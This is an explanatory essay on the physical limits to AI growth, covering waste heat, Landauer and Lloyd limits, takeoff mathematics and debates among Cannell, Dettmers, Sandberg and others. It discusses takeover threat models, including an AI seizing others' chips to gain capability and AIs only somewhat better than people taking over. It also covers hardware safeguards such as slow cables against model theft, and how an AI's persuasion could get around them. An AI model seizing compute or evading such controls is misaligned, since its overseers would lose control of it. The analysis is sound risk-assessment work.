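Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, reflects 30% and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Extra heat of 1.2 × 10^15 watts would equal 1% of the absorbed sunlight.

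The heat an object radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. To radiate 1% more, Earth has to become warmer by a factor of 1.01^(1/4), or about 1.0025. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin, so the warming is

255 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.6 °C.

Greenhouse gases keep the surface warmer than 255 kelvin, but to a first approximation it warms by the same amount. This estimate leaves out feedbacks, which would probably make the final warming larger. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

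A power supply of 1.2 × 10^15 watts would be about 40,000 times what AI needed at the end of 2025 and some sixty times what humanity uses for all purposes. If AI's power use grew 60% a year, it would reach that level in 23 years. Leaving out cooling, that supply could run about 29 trillion copies of Karnofsky's human-level AI on the GB200 chips of 2026, or around 3,500 for every person alive.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital. The 23 years are consistent with this only if all the power stations are built. If those stations burned fossil fuels, their carbon dioxide would warm the planet long before their direct heat mattered.

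How much heat power generation adds to the Earth depends on the source. Zhu and Zhu explain that fossil and nuclear power release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, while solar and wind power redirect energy that was already going to warm the Earth. Solar panels can still add some heat, because a dark panel on bright desert sand absorbs sunlight that the sand would have reflected.

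*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) discusses a more extreme threshold, proposed by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They calculate that growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand, would reach it in 67 years. Consumption would grow about 22,000-fold in that time. Boiling takes roughly 4 × 10^17 watts of extra heat, so the 67-year figure is right only if growth starts from about 20 terawatts, humanity's total energy use. Starting from AI's 30 gigawatts, the same growth rate would take about 110 years. As DSHR's Blog points out, Earth would become uninhabitable for people well before its surface reached 100 °C.

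### The Sun's output and the limits beyond it

Computers in space don't heat the Earth, but they are harder to cool because no air or water carries the heat away. Zhu and Zhu estimate that shedding gigawatts of heat in orbit would take radiators covering several square kilometres.

The next ceiling is the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 10^16 times the power AI needed at the end of 2025. A computer that used all of it could perform at most 1.3 × 10^46 FLOP/s under Landauer's limit, assuming room temperature and 10 bit erasures per FLOP. If each FLOP takes 1,000 bit operations, that is 1.3 × 10^49 operations per second, about a fortieth of the quantum limit for the one-kilogram ultimate laptop.

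Anyone computing with ordinary logic would therefore run out of sunlight long before the quantum speed limit affected a machine of any useful size. To approach that limit, they would have to erase almost no information or find a far larger source of energy. Gravity would become a limit even later, and only for a computer of astronomical size.

### The room for improvement by Forethought's estimate

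Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research group Forethought, estimate how much each of the three loops that could drive a takeoff could still increase effective compute, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles. They estimate about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from making more chips on Earth, with another 9 if chips could use all the Sun's energy. The summary of a companion paper, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), gives 13 for software, but its tables give 12.

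The chip-technology figure is the best supported. It is the gap between today's efficiency of about 10^13 FLOP per joule and Landauer's limit of 3 × 10^19, rounded down from 6.5 orders of magnitude. Ordinary chips can gain only about 2 of those orders, though reversible computing might add more.

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues start from AI's share of the world's electricity, which they put at 0.1% to 0.3%. They suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing the rest of the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion.

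The 3,000-fold increase is very generous. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is 6 × 10^16 watts, half of all the sunlight Earth absorbs. Even very efficient panels would have to cover most of the planet, including the oceans. Some of the 5 orders of magnitude have also been used up already, because AI's share of electricity has risen several-fold if one counts chips at full power. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, four of the five orders remain.

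At the end of those 5 orders of magnitude, AI would use roughly 0.8 to 2.4 × 10^15 watts, or about 1% to 2% of absorbed sunlight. If nuclear or fossil power supplied this energy, the waste heat would warm the Earth by 0.4 to 1.3 °C before feedbacks. The first serious effects of waste heat would therefore appear at about the same level of power use as the energy ceiling on Earth.

The software figure has two parts. The first is the gap of 5 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues estimate between the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime of learning and the 10^29 FLOP of training a future model. Better software could close this gap if each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's.

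They then add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and they have to share ideas through language. The brain's design also came from evolution's blind search, under biological constraints that don't apply to computers. The total is 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

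Each part could be badly wrong. The 5 orders of magnitude depend on how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith gives a probability of up to 10% that matching the brain takes 10^21 FLOP/s. In that case, thirty years of learning would take 10^30 FLOP, the model would already be more efficient than a person, and the 5 orders would disappear. They would also shrink if AI reached human level with a smaller training run, because there would be less inefficiency left to remove.

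The improvements beyond the brain are even less certain. This part of the estimate comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In a discussion of the paper, Davidson said he had interviewed people about possible gains, asked them to guess how large they would be, and had others review the results. He called the allowance for all other possible improvements "especially ungrounded".

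This weakness matters because software is the one loop that needs no new chips, power stations or permits. If 12 orders of magnitude of software progress are available, a takeoff could go a long way before supply limits stopped it, but with only 3 it would soon need new hardware. Davidson and colleagues take the lower figure seriously. In one of their scenarios, software progresses rapidly for about 3 orders of magnitude and then slows, after which better chips and more factories drive slower growth.

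### How long growth takes to reach a ceiling

Fast enough growth could reach even a distant limit soon. Lloyd estimated the gap between the computers of 2000 and the ultimate laptop at about forty orders of magnitude. That is about 133 doublings, or 266 years at one doubling every two years. Lloyd rounded this to 250 years and thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last.

Recent growth rates imply very different times to cover forty orders of magnitude. It would take 111 years at 2.3-fold a year and 84 years at threefold. Davidson and colleagues report that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, with about 4.2-fold from hardware and 3-fold from better algorithms. At that rate, it would take forty years.

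Lloyd's limit applies to one kilogram of matter, but the world's stock of AI computing grows mainly because factories make more chips, which doesn't bring any kilogram closer to that limit. Growth in chip efficiency is a closer comparison. It is 40% a year, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, and at that rate Lloyd's forty orders of magnitude would still take about 270 years.

The table applies the same arithmetic to each ceiling. Power and stock figures start from late 2025, and chip efficiency starts from Nvidia's Rubin. The figures for the ultimate laptop start from an H100 module, treated as weighing a kilogram, with its speed assumed to grow by 40% a year.

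| Ceiling | Growth needed | Assumed pace | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run uses every AI chip | 40-fold | Training 4.5-fold a year, stock 2.3-fold | 5 to 6 |
| AI uses as much electricity as the whole world in 2025 | 90-fold | 60% a year | 10 |
| Ordinary chips reach their efficiency limit | 130- to 240-fold | 40% a year | 15 |
| AI's heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | 40,000-fold | 60% a year | 23 |
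| Chips reach Landauer's limit, at 10 erasures per FLOP | 3.6 million-fold | 40% a year | 45 |
| AI uses the Sun's whole output | 10^16-fold | 60% a year | 79 |
| One kilogram reaches the ultimate laptop's speed | 5 × 10^32-fold | 40% a year | 220 |

The later dates are not forecasts. Growth would probably slow at one of the first two limits, which would delay the rest. A takeoff could also bring the dates forward, because AI would raise the growth rate.

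Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably double every day eventually, a hundred times as fast as it has recently. Developers can already test some software improvements within a day. They cite fruit flies as evidence that computing hardware might multiply that fast, because a fly population, and with it the number of fly brains, can double in about a day. They concede that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run arbitrary programs, and that flexible hardware might take longer to make.

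| Room for growth | Orders of magnitude | At tenfold a year | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 years | 40 days |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 18 years | 60 days |
| All three loops, using energy on Earth | 23 | 23 years | 76 days |
| All three loops, using all the Sun's energy | 32 | 32 years | 106 days |

Current delays are far longer than a day. Training a leading model takes about three months. At recent rates of production, Nvidia needs about a year to make as many AI chips as it has already sold. A new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten these delays, but nobody knows by how much.

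Energy also limits the rate of growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* points out that an economy running on solar panels can grow only as fast as the panels generate the energy needed to make more of them. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, and all the energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels can grow at most 2.7-fold a year. The 3,000-fold increase in energy supply would then take at least eight years, no matter how capable the AI in charge is.

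### A ceiling barely delays a runaway

Some models of takeoff produce growth faster than any exponential. In a simple one, capability *I* improves at a rate proportional to its own square:

d*I*/d*t* = *aI*².

A system that is twice as capable improves four times as fast. If capability starts at *I*₀, the solution is

*I*(*t*) = *I*₀/(1 − *t*/*T*), where *T* = 1/(*aI*₀).

Capability becomes infinite at time *T*, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so some limit must stop the growth before *T*. If that limit is a million times the starting level, the solution reaches it when 1 − *t*/*T* is one millionth. For a *T* of ten years, that is about five minutes before the blow-up. If the limit is only a thousand times the starting level, the solution reaches it about three and a half days before the blow-up.

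Delays change the timing much more. In the ten-year example, capability first doubles after five years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. If no doubling can take less than three months, because each one requires a new training run, growth follows the formula until capability reaches about 20 times its starting level, after nine and a half years. The rest of the million-fold increase then takes nearly four years instead of six months.

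The square is also an extreme assumption. Davidson and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by how many times its output doubles when the total research effort doubles. They estimate 1.2 for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If this number is *r* and the research effort available at any time is proportional to *I*, then d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I* to the power 2 − 1/*r*. The exponent is about 1.17 when *r* is 1.2, and it would reach 2 only if *r* were infinite.

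Growth with that exponent still blows up, but much less abruptly. It reaches a ceiling a million times above the start with a tenth of the time to the blow-up remaining, and a ceiling 10¹² times above the start with a hundredth remaining. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and growth never blows up. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software progress would accelerate on its own at about 50%. Their estimate rises to about 75% with better chips and 90% with more chip factories as well, again leaving out human obstacles.

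### When limits on power rule out a blow-up

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when limits on power and data transfer are enough to prevent a blow-up. They express the rate of improvement as the product of two factors. The first is how fast the hardware can process information, which depends on its power supply, memory bandwidth and the speed of its external connections. The second, Φ(*I*), describes how much faster a more capable system improves with the same hardware.

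If the hardware's rate can never exceed a fixed cap *c*, then d*I*/d*t* is at most *c*Φ(*I*). The time needed to reach infinite capability is therefore at least

(1/*c*) ∫ d*I*/Φ(*I*),

with the integral running from *I*₀ to infinity. If the integral is infinite, capability can't blow up in any finite time. This is the case if Φ grows no faster than in proportion to *I*. For Φ(*I*) = *I*, the integral is a logarithm, which increases without end, and growth is at most exponential.

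For Φ(*I*) = *I*², the integral is only 1/*I*₀. Halving the power cap at least doubles the minimum time to blow-up, but no fixed cap above zero rules out blow-up. The same is true for an exponent of 1.17. The result of Jafari and colleagues therefore can't exclude a takeoff in which only software improves, on a fixed stock of chips, because that scenario already includes hardware limits. The limit on how good software can become prevents infinite growth in that case.

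Their own measure of capability has such a limit. They propose scoring a system by how far its errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen towards the lowest possible level. The score can't rise once the errors reach that level, so capability on this measure can't become infinite, whatever the exponent, if the assumed minimum errors are correct.

Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating the exponent from a developer's records by checking whether the rate of improvement grows more than proportionally with capability. An exponent that stayed at or below 1 would be evidence against a blow-up, but not against a rapid takeoff. A system that doubled its capability every month would have an exponent of 1 and be about a million times more capable after twenty months.

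## Can the limits be used to argue for or against near-term danger?

The fundamental limits are too far away to stop a takeover or the early part of a takeoff. Anyone who wants to rule out near-term danger on physical grounds needs a tighter limit, and several writers have proposed one. Others argue that the distance to the limits is a reason to worry. Most of these arguments combine fundamental physics with assumptions about engineering, and their conclusions usually depend on those assumptions.

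### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell has made the most detailed case against a sudden leap. In his LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the human brain is about as efficient as any conventional computer of its size and power consumption can be. A conventional computer here is one that erases information and loses its signal energy as heat, as brains and today's chips do.

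If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits, hardware could still improve a millionfold after AI matched the brain. Cannell estimates that this would take perhaps two decades of ordinary progress, though an AI designing its own chips might do it much faster. If the brain is already close to the limits, matching it will use up most of the possible improvement, leaving little room for a sudden advance afterwards.

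His energy calculation starts with how much energy a switch needs to be reliable. One electronvolt (eV) is about 56 times Landauer's limit at room temperature. By his figures, a switch that uses 0.02 eV is wrong almost half the time, one that uses 0.1 eV is wrong about 1% of the time, and one that uses 1 eV almost never fails. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that every tile loses up to 1 eV when a bit passes. Moving a bit one millimetre therefore takes roughly 100 femtojoules, or 10 femtojoules at very low voltages with error correction. Real chips use similar amounts. He puts the total for all the brain's wiring at between 0.1 and 1 watt.

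The synapses need about as much again. Cannell treats each signal at a synapse as an analog multiplication, in which the size of a current represents a number. Matching the precision of 8-bit arithmetic takes about 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer, random noise would make the result too imprecise. He estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts, which would put it within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

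Energy also explains why brains are slow. A chip can switch about a million times as fast as a neuron can fire. But an artificial brain with the same design as a biological one would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times the speed, and at a million times the speed it would use 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the Sun.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell uses physical limits to argue against Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that becomes vastly more capable within hours or days. Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replies that the brain performs perhaps 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules each. A millionfold improvement would leave less than 1 eV for a whole multiplication. Only a reversible computer could work on so little energy, and he expects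 such a machine to be much larger, slower or more prone to error.

Cannell doesn't think nanotechnology gets around this. Living cells already copy themselves close to the thermodynamic limit, so he expects workable nanomachines to resemble cells. A computer built from them would be something like a million brains in vats, which would need years of training.

### The dispute over reliability and wires

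*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, disputed the physics. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but thermodynamics doesn't require the computer to lose that energy, and in principle the computer can recover everything above *kT* ln 2. Cannell replied that every conventional computer does lose it, and that recovering it counts as reversible computing.

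DaemonicSigil also saw no reason why multiplication had to be analog. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers might erase as few as 16 bits, at a minimum of about 0.3 eV, compared with Cannell's 6,000 eV. Cannell objected that this ignores the circuit and its wires. The gate counts given earlier help explain the gap. A schoolbook 8-bit multiplier has 320 gates, which would use 320 eV at 1 eV each. If every gate has five transistors and every transistor needs ten of Cannell's wire tiles, the wires add another 16,000 eV, so whether Cannell is right depends mostly on how much energy the wires use.

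Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, also denies that the loss in wires is a fundamental limit. Byrnes's example is a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in about a picosecond, a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. No section of the wire copies a bit from its neighbour, so nothing is erased and Landauer's limit doesn't apply.

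Another user, spxtr, worked out a counterexample with a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. If you send in 1 watt at frequencies up to 5 gigahertz, about nine-tenths of it turns into heat on the way. Shannon's formula gives the most information the cable can carry:

capacity = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies, *S* the signal power that arrives and *N* the noise power. With *S* at about 0.09 watts and only thermal noise, about 3 × 10^-11 watts, the capacity is 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the lost power by that rate and by the cable's 100,000 millimetres gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure.

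Cannell answered that he had meant the tiny wires on chips, and that a thick cable saves energy by taking up space. He added that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules, but this range is also below his lower figure.

Cannell's model does predict the energy that chip wires use at 1 volt, but so does the ordinary formula for charging a wire, ½*CV*². A millimetre of chip wire has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads, so the formula gives 100 femtojoules at 1 volt. At 0.1 volts it gives only 1 femtojoule, a tenth of what Cannell's model requires. The match at 1 volt is therefore no evidence for the tiles in his model.

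Cannell helped fund a contest for the best technical arguments about his claims, and Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and spxtr were among the four winners. The organiser, Gietelink Oldenziel, writes in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he once gave a talk on Cannell's view but has since become much more sceptical. He calls himself a layman and judges the tile model "likely invalid", but still finds many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

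Cannell's conclusion about ordinary chips may hold even though its derivation fails. Ho and colleagues, using the standard formulas, estimate that such chips could become about a hundred times as efficient as the brain if Carlsmith's preferred figure for the brain is right, but no more than equally efficient if the top of his synapse range is right. In either case, ordinary chips seem unable to reach a millionfold advantage.

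But this is an engineering limit, as DaemonicSigil stresses, and it holds only as long as nobody makes superconducting wires, short-range optical links or some other alternative practical. Cannell conceded that he should say "conventional computation" when discussing limits, but maintained that his argument needs nothing stronger, because Yudkowsky's scenario has an AI improving itself in the near future on ordinary chips. Cannell compares himself to the Manhattan Project physicists who checked whether a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule out that one danger without showing that no future technology could ever ignite the atmosphere.

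The bigger gap in the argument is software. Limits on energy per operation don't restrict how much more an AI can get from each operation by rewriting its own code. Cannell gives reasons to think the brain's methods are efficient too. People recognise objects in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen or so steps from one group of neurons to the next. Evolution also arrived at similar brains in distant lineages, including primates, whales and elephants, and AI researchers then rediscovered neural networks. He admits that this case is "softer and less quantitative", and he gives no number to compare with Davidson and colleagues' very uncertain 12 orders of magnitude for software.

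### How many minds a brain-level ceiling allows

Suppose Cannell is entirely right and no machine ever thinks using less power than a brain. The table shows how many human-level minds could still run on the 5 gigawatts that a leading company may have by the end of 2026, and on the 44 gigawatts that all the world's AI chips would need. The last column assumes ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Power per mind | One company (5 GW) | All AI chips (44 GW) | Electricity per hour |
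|---|---|---|---|
| 20 watts, like a brain | 250 million | 2.2 billion | 0.2 cents |
| 1 kilowatt, Cannell's estimate for chips of 2021 | 5 million | 44 million | 10 cents |
| 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times a brain | 25,000 | 220,000 | $20 |

The middle row is the most realistic. The price of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that each mind needs 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which takes about two H100s using about 2 kilowatts in total. At that power per mind, one company could run millions of human-level minds even if chips never improved again.

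Cannell draws the same conclusion. He thinks the world could support billions of artificial minds at a kilowatt each, or up to a trillion at 10 watts each, without dramatically increasing its power production. The takeover stories require minds that run at no more than a hundred times human speed, and his figures allow for faster ones. The artificial brain that runs a thousand times faster than a human one on 10 kilowatts gives off heat about as densely as an ordinary graphics chip, and its electricity would cost a dollar an hour.

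Cannell has used the brain's efficiency to argue that human-level AI is close. If the brain is near the physical limit, it can't be performing vastly more computation than good chips could on the same 20 watts, so today's chips should be enough to match it. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how sudden progress will be, and expects it to be smooth but "crazy transformative", with a singularity around 2048.

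A sudden leap could also come from seizing other people's chips, and Cannell tried to bound that too. He assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP and that each level beyond it takes ten times as much as the last. The world had fewer than a million high-end chips when he wrote, and together they could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. If training a human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP, an AI that controlled all of those chips couldn't get one level above human in a week.

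The supply of chips has since outgrown this bound. Forty million H100-equivalents at full speed perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP a day, enough for two levels in a week. A company with 15% of them could manage one level, or three if human-level training takes only 10^24 FLOP. Nobody knows how much more dangerous an AI becomes with each level. Cannell also points out that people will have better AI helping them by then. Still, supply limits, unlike physical ones, can loosen thirtyfold in a few years.

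### Landauer's limit as a proof against an intelligence explosion

In *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, the LessWrong user hippke uses Landauer's limit to argue that AI growth would probably break down before it reached a singularity. hippke assumes that reversible computing is impractical, so computing requires a minimum amount of energy; that algorithms will eventually stop improving; and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it. For example, an AI that scored 200 on some scale of intelligence might need ten times the power to gain a few more points.

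The price floor of about one euro for 10^22 FLOP is an engineering limit, even though the argument for it appeals to Landauer. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a euro buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, so the floor implies 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues give almost exactly this figure as the limit for ordinary chips using 16-bit numbers. Landauer's limit would allow between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as many FLOP for the same money.

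At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, a human-level mind uses 3 × 10^21 FLOP a year, which would cost about 30 cents in electricity. One commenter on LessWrong says a machine could be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain and still run for less than the minimum wage in many countries. That is optimistic at the table's electricity price, but at half that price the machine would cost $10 an hour to run.

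Another reply cites humans as proof of what is possible. A very intelligent person's brain uses about 3 megawatt-hours by the age of twenty, so physics permits training a mind of that quality for a few hundred dollars' worth of electricity. Hippke objects that evolution had already spent millions of years on the design. This objection bears on how hard it is to invent such a mind, which has to be done only once.

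Hippke's best point is that nobody knows whether minds can be much more intelligent than the cleverest people, and intelligence may level off a little above them. This isn't a question about energy, so Landauer's limit doesn't help to answer it. Critics replied that growth in intelligence could go far beyond the human level before it breaks down.

In a 2022 LessWrong exchange, the user Noosphere89 called Landauer's limit a "firebreak" against fast takeoff. The argument was that a slightly superhuman AI would need more computing to become more intelligent, more computing takes more energy, and power stations take time to build. Noosphere89 thought this assumed only ordinary computers and the laws of thermodynamics. Noosphere89 still put the risk of catastrophe this century at 30% to 60% and believed that a superhuman AI could take over within several years.

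Gwern replied that the argument rested on a "skyscraper of assumptions", each more doubtful than Landauer's limit. For example, the conclusion fails if the AI finds a better algorithm or if its makers had been training it inefficiently. Gwern then multiplied Lloyd's speed limit for a kilogram by the mass of the Earth and gave the answer as 3 × 10^65 operations per second. In a footnote, Gwern admitted that this was a lie and that the true answer is 3 × 10^75. Gwern concluded that the most reliable parts of such a proof are also the least important, since the error of ten orders of magnitude had made no difference to the argument because both numbers are far above the speed of any real computer.

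Noosphere89 answered that Landauer's limit is much tighter than Lloyd's for ordinary computers, and accepted that practical reversible or quantum computers would defeat the argument. But present chips use between 150,000 and 15 million times the minimum energy set by even the tighter limit. An AI that improved its software for a few weeks on existing chips wouldn't come near that limit. Noosphere89 is right that power stations take years to build, but that would be true even if Landauer's limit didn't exist.

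### Dettmers on the physical reality of computation

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers bases his case on how real chips work. He explains that a computer has to bring data together before it can combine them, and that moving data takes more resources as the distance grows. For example, a processor's small caches are faster than its large ones, even though all of them use the same technology, because data in a large cache have further to travel. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources and memory takes relatively more. A chip's memory can be too slow to supply the data the chip needs to reach its rated speed.

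In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the computer scientist Hennessy shows a table in which fetching data from memory outside the chip takes over a thousand times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication.

Dettmers argues that graphics chips reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, makers have relied on one-time gains from faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and shorter numbers. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to offset that growth, but now progress requires more spending, so in December 2025 he predicted that scaling had one or two years left. He thinks a superintelligence would face the same diminishing returns, so it could only fill gaps and would not set off runaway improvement.

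Dan Fu, who works on making chips run AI software faster, published a reply a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), his employer's summary, reports that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and that chips serving customers often use less than 10%. The models of 2025 had also trained on older hardware. Fu therefore thinks better software could get another order of magnitude of performance from existing chips. The two men debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Their accounts partly overlap, because the slow memory Dettmers describes is one reason chips sit idle. They disagree about how much of the idle time programmers can recover.

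Events since then support part of what Dettmers wrote. The energy efficiency of 16-bit arithmetic has improved only slowly since 2022, and chipmakers can hardly use fewer bits per number than they already do. But developers can buy more chips even if each chip stops improving, and the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. His forecast that scaling will end depends on how much investors will pay, so it could still come true, but no law of physics sets the date.

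Dettmers argues that human intelligence is already at a physical limit, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her gut couldn't absorb enough energy if human brains were any larger. That may be a limit on human bodies, but it doesn't apply to a data centre, which draws its energy from power stations.

Dettmers also defines AGI as including physical work, and doubts that robots will do much of it economically. By this definition, an AI that could do every job a person can do at a computer would not count as AGI, although it is what Karnofsky's story requires. Dettmers is not sceptical about present AI. A month after the post, he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and disclosed that AI had written most of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

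### The trillionfold improvement

Lawrence Krauss once argued, based on energy use, that thinking machines were at least a century away. He estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, while the brain uses 10 watts. Closing that trillionfold gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years if each doubling took three years.

Anders Sandberg answered Krauss in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. Ten terawatts would have powered 4 × 10^20 operations a second at the average efficiency of computers then in use, and 10^22 on good graphics chips. Both figures are higher than most estimates of the brain's operations per second. Sandberg comments that you can get any energy figure you like by choosing how many operations to assume for the brain. Efficiency had also been doubling every 1.57 years, about twice as fast as Krauss assumed, which cuts his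 estimate of 120 years to 63.

Newer chips have weakened the claim further. Rubin chips can perform 10^22 8-bit FLOP/s on about a gigawatt, a ten-thousandth of the power in Krauss's estimate. If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith's preferred estimate has it, they could do so on about 100 watts.

Sandberg's deeper objection is that a machine needn't do a task the way a brain does. A person might take an hour to add up a thousand numbers, using billions of neurons, while a computer does it almost instantly with a few thousand operations. The brain's energy use therefore shows that thought is possible on 20 watts, but doesn't set a minimum for a machine. Krauss based his figure of a trillion on the engineering of the time and a guess about the brain, not on any fundamental limit. Sandberg concludes that reassurance requires a tighter constraint than an energy estimate.

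### The argument from headroom

Yudkowsky and Soares use the distance to the limits as a reason for concern. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they argue that brains are far from what physics allows and that machines could come much closer. Such machines could think tens of thousands of times faster than people, work without sleep, copy themselves and exchange experiences. They might also think better.

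The size of this headroom for energy depends on what counts as a computation. Sandberg gives two calculations. In the first, he treats every synapse as if it ran a detailed simulation of a nerve cell's electrical currents, at 1.2 million FLOP a second. Even if each FLOP erased only one bit, the brain would use only about ten times the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. In the second, he counts the information that a simple model of a neuron loses, about one bit each time it fires. The brain would then use about 11 orders of magnitude more energy than the minimum. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million lies between the two, and Landauer's limit doesn't determine which count is right.

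AI's potential to surpass humans in speed and ease of copying is more certain than its potential to surpass them in quality of thought. Transistors already switch far faster than neurons fire, and anyone can copy a file. Minds with these advantages would be well within the limits of fundamental physics, so nobody can dismiss superhuman AI as physically impossible. Quality of thought has no comparable measure, and physics does not rule out the possibility, raised by Hippke, that intelligence levels off not far above the human range.

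None of this shows that such minds are near. The physical limits were the same in 1950, when no computer could hold a conversation. How soon anyone builds a better mind depends on algorithms, chips and money. The limits also don't determine what goals such a mind would have. A mind that thought ten thousand times faster than ours could be hostile, helpful or indifferent, so Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate arguments about how AI systems acquire goals to show that it would be dangerous.

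They also argue that a strong advantage in one or two respects might be enough, citing the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The comparison is loose, because the Spanish also had local allies and were helped by European diseases. But if it holds, a takeover by AIs only somewhat better than people would need very little of the improvement that physics allows, and even Cannell's ceiling would permit it.

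### Using physical limits as safeguards

People can also impose physical limits on purpose. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues that developers rely too much on software, data and rules to make AI behave. In ongoing work, Young aims to show that even a simplified version of the problem an AI faces in checking the meaning of its own behaviour is NP-complete, and so probably intractable in the worst case. Young also argues that no specification of a vague idea such as "harm" can be complete, and therefore proposes safety bounds that hardware enforces regardless of the software's state.

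A fuse cuts the current regardless of which program is running, and a slow cable could protect an AI model from theft in the same way. A model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 × 10^13 bits. If the only line out of the building can carry a million bits a second, even a skilled thief would need about 15 months to copy the whole model through it.

Limits on power and bandwidth, such as a fuse or a slow cable, are useful because engineers can set them where they matter, many orders of magnitude below anything in Lloyd's calculations. They are also easier to check than an AI's intentions. But a cable limited to a million bits a second is still more than fast enough to send persuasive messages or instructions to other machines, and better software can do more with the same power. The owner can also replace the fuse or cable with a bigger one, and a rival's progress or an AI's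 advice might tempt them to.
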